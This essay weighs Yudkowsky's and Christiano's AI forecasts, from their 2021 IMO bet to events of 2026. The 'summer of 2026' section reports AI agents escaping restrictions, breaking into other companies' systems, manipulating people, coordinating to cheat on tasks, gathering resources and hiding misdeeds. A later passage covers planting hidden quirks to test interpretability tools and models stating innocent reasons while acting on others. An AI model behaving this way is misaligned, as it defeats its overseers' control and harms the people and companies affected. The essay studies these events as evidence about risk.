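Yudkowsky and Christiano once tried to find a test of their views. While arguing in November 2021 about how AI would develop, they looked for an event to which they gave different odds, and chose AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

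Yudkowsky and Christiano scored their forecasts in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. A commenter under the terms of the wager later noted that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed this. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so his separate forecast about the hardest problem held up.

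Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought gold unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the result was hardly surprising when it came, because Google's system had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad that May. The surprising part was how much AI had improved since 2021.

Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost the bet, he expected to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet had nothing to do with whether AI would turn on people.

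Christiano had first suggested that an observer who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him if Yudkowsky won. If a computer did well enough at school mathematics for Yudkowsky to win, an observer who averaged a 20% risk of doom from Christiano with 99% from Yudkowsky would go from about 60% to 73%. A reader objected that this was far too large a change, and Christiano mostly agreed, since each man had thought about the question for only a few hours.

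The search for a bet is more revealing than the bet's result, because Christiano and Yudkowsky, both well informed and both trying, agreed on only one wager, about mathematics. Christiano wrote that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make surprising predictions, and had found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several things that seemed likelier in Christiano's future than in his own, such as $10 trillion spent on training one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. When the mathematics wager resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

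(A commenter who later reread part of their debate thought Christiano looked mildly better overall. He had expected AI to earn a lot of money and to improve smoothly at programming before AGI arrived, while Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.)

### What the 2022 posts claimed about the years before AGI

The dignity post and the List do contain claims about the present, and people could check some of them by December 2026. We learn more from checking a claim if an informed opponent expected something else, so the table compares eight of these claims with Christiano's view at the time.

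| Yudkowsky's claim or expectation | Christiano's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Disaster comes without smaller, survivable failures first | Smaller failures come first |
| Systems may behave well to fool their testers | They may, but researchers can study this early |
| Several AIs can act as one | Early machines are too messy to make binding secret deals |
| Tools for reading networks stay far behind | More hopeful |
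| AIs think in ways people cannot follow | More hopeful about reading them |
| Abilities jump, and safeguards fail together | Improvement is fast but gradual |
| Nobody will listen to those who understand | Nearly as gloomy about governments |
| AI organisations have no plan for survival | No clear disagreement |

### The summer of 2026

Events inside the AI companies bear on the first three. *One Year Closer*, a review by Yudkowsky and colleagues on the book's first anniversary, reports that AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began breaking into other companies' systems in July. It also reports a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. It adds that large groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, pressured one another, and chose leaders.

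Christiano was right that smaller failures would come first, since these incidents killed nobody and gave the public something concrete to worry about. But a warning is useful only if people hear it. According to the review, OpenAI admitted only part of what had happened at the end of July, and the events later proved much worse than its first statements implied. This uncomfortably resembles the scene in the dignity post in which managers hear an alarm and carry on.

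The agents' behaviour also supports two parts of the List. They acquired resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, even though they were only pursuing a good score. The attempts at concealment that Gioino reported are weaker support, because hiding a particular misdeed is much less than pretending to be friendly for years while waiting to attack, and people did find out. This doesn't prove hidden hostility, but it makes it harder to say that nobody has any specific evidence of AIs concealing things, as Barnett and colleagues could still say with some justification in 2025.

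On coordination, Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth than Christiano. The agents cooperated against their instructions, and as far as anyone has shown, they did so without first making the kind of binding deal that Christiano doubted they could make. But all of these agents came from one company, which weakens the evidence. A builder who wants one AI to check another could use systems with different origins and reward the checker for exposing the other.

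One could ask whether the review would have counted a quiet summer as evidence against its theory. It opened "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The review had not set a date, so being alive in September 2026 did not count against the theory, but a reader who wants to test it needs to know beforehand what sort of year would contradict it.

Some readers did change their minds, so for them the question was open to evidence, whether or not it was for Yudkowsky. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, had put his figure at 3.38% about a year earlier, so his odds of doom rose about sixfold. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author was frightened by the List in 2022, drifted towards more moderate views, and found the 2025 book distinctly underwhelming before the events of 2026.

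### Reading the machines

To test whether a tool can find hidden motives, researchers need a model whose hidden motive they already know, so they plant a harmless oddity in one and see whether the tool finds it. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a project that did this in 54 versions of two small language models, using seven training methods. One group of models preferred Italian food, and another was fixated on submarines. The researchers concluded that their results "cast substantial doubt on the validity" of such models as stand-ins for models with real hidden motives, because how easily a tool reads a model depends strongly on how the oddity was planted.

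This indirectly supports Yudkowsky's low expectations. The tools may be better or worse than their scores suggest, and four years after the List, researchers were still arguing about how to measure them. The models were also tiny by current standards. An optimist could fairly say that fields improve by finding flaws in their tests, though a pessimist could fairly object that this one was found rather late.

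The record on opaque thinking is better for the optimists. Sable, the AI in the book's central story, reasons in raw lists of numbers that no human can read. The video channel AI in Context changed this detail when it retold the story. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that today's most powerful models don't reason that way, although they plausibly could within a few years. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and people can check it for signs of trouble, which is more than the List led anyone to expect. But the network that produces those words remains mostly unread, and a model could write down innocent reasons while acting on others. Yudkowsky's claim about the inside of the machine therefore stands.

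### Fast or sudden

AI improved faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on world politics, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reports that by early March, her January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too low.

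None of this shows the kind of jump the List describes, in which a system's abilities suddenly spread to new fields and its safeguards fail together. Forecasters can underestimate progress even when it is smooth. Yudkowsky and colleagues do write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state by March 2026, a phrase that suggests the company had not planned for it. Even so, Anthropic noticed the ability and, in April, announced a project to head off the resulting security crisis. So far, the evidence fits Christiano's picture better. Yudkowsky can say that the jump is still to come, but he never gave a date for it, which is what his critics complain about.

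### Who listened, and who had a plan

The forecast that nobody would listen has proved the least accurate. MIRI wrote in its 2025 fundraising appeal that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI had reason to say so when asking for donations, but others noticed the change too. *Today might be my last birthday* describes once paying little attention to governments, because they did not seem sane enough to intervene, and now believing that some people in them will listen to scientists.

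The largest audience came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Osterhout (2026) reproduces the post, showing 169 million views, in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. *So where's this AI thing going* takes the post and a public statement from OpenAI's chief scientist as signs that the range of respectable opinion was shifting.

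Wennerberg (2026) thinks very few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, he recounts asking at a book talk why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with those who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wondered how Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion after what Bremmer described as six weeks in the job. Governments had not agreed to stop anything by December. If Yudkowsky meant that no one would act in time, his forecast could still prove right. But he wrote that nobody would listen, and a great many people did, whether or not they believed the warnings.

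Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do about it. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about the AI organisations. Coxon, who had worked on training at both companies, thought they were racing towards machines that improve themselves, but by November Dario Amodei had published detailed proposals for outside testing and delays. These are rules for proceeding more carefully, and they need not be a method for making a superintelligence safe. Whether the companies now have a plan depends on which of these counts as one. Yudkowsky asked for a plan that its owners had spent decades trying to break, so nothing the companies did in four years could have proved him wrong.

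### A date for thinking again

Valentine, who had helped run CFAR's rationality workshops, tried to set a test from outside. On 21 June 2025, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he proposed that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far. Investors give the instruction in advance because they may not think clearly later.

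He suspected that some of the fear came from private distress. He thought people who had carried pain since infancy might express it by describing the world as ever more horrifying, and feel briefly heard when others agreed. He compared the resulting talk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. He did not deny that AI was a real danger, and he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He also acknowledged that his own theory would be hard to disprove to someone who felt sure of the danger, the same fault he had found in others.

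The head administrator of LessWrong replied that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so about 80% of the forecasts on record would be consistent with an ordinary-looking 2028. Valentine had not known this. He asked whether it meant there would be no relevant evidence about most of the forecasts by then, and hoped that people would find ways to test them sooner.

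The arithmetic supports the administrator. Survival is evidence against doom, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the twenty years from the start of 2026. If nothing has happened by January 2028, the figure should fall only to 89%. If nothing has happened by 2036, it should be about 82%.

A second, more damaging objection came from a commenter who pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that AGI was further off, but would provide little evidence about how dangerous it would be on arrival. The obvious test of the danger was to build a superintelligence and see, which the commenter likened to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. He would be somewhat reassured if the first such systems needed enormous amounts of computing power, or if algorithms improved slowly even with AI writing much of the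 code. People can observe these things beforehand, and they are better tests than a date.

Valentine also asked how anyone could tell whether the gloom came from the facts or from the people. One way is to check whether forecasters ever revise their predictions in a less alarming direction, which they would not do if their gloom only ever grew. Some have done so. FutureSearch, which helped produce the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe, reports that its colleagues' dates for AI better than the best company programmers moved later during 2025, to 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and about 2032 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo said under Valentine's post that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen. Another commenter had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045 since the 2000s, moved away from this estimate by 2018 because nothing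 like ChatGPT existed, and returned to it when ChatGPT appeared.

*AI 2027* also answers the claim that pessimists name no tests, because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to roughly 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, and the best system had reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. MIRI published no forecasts of this kind with its 2022 posts. But the grades measure the speed of progress, so a reader could accept them all and still think the AI at the end of the story would be friendly.

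By late 2026 Valentine's condition looked unlikely to apply, because that summer's agents had already made the world feel quite different from June 2025. jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in November that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would start in 2027. If it has not started by January 2028, that estimate will have been wrong, and people will still be able to cite Valentine's post. MIRI's leaders have allowed for a longer timeline. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.
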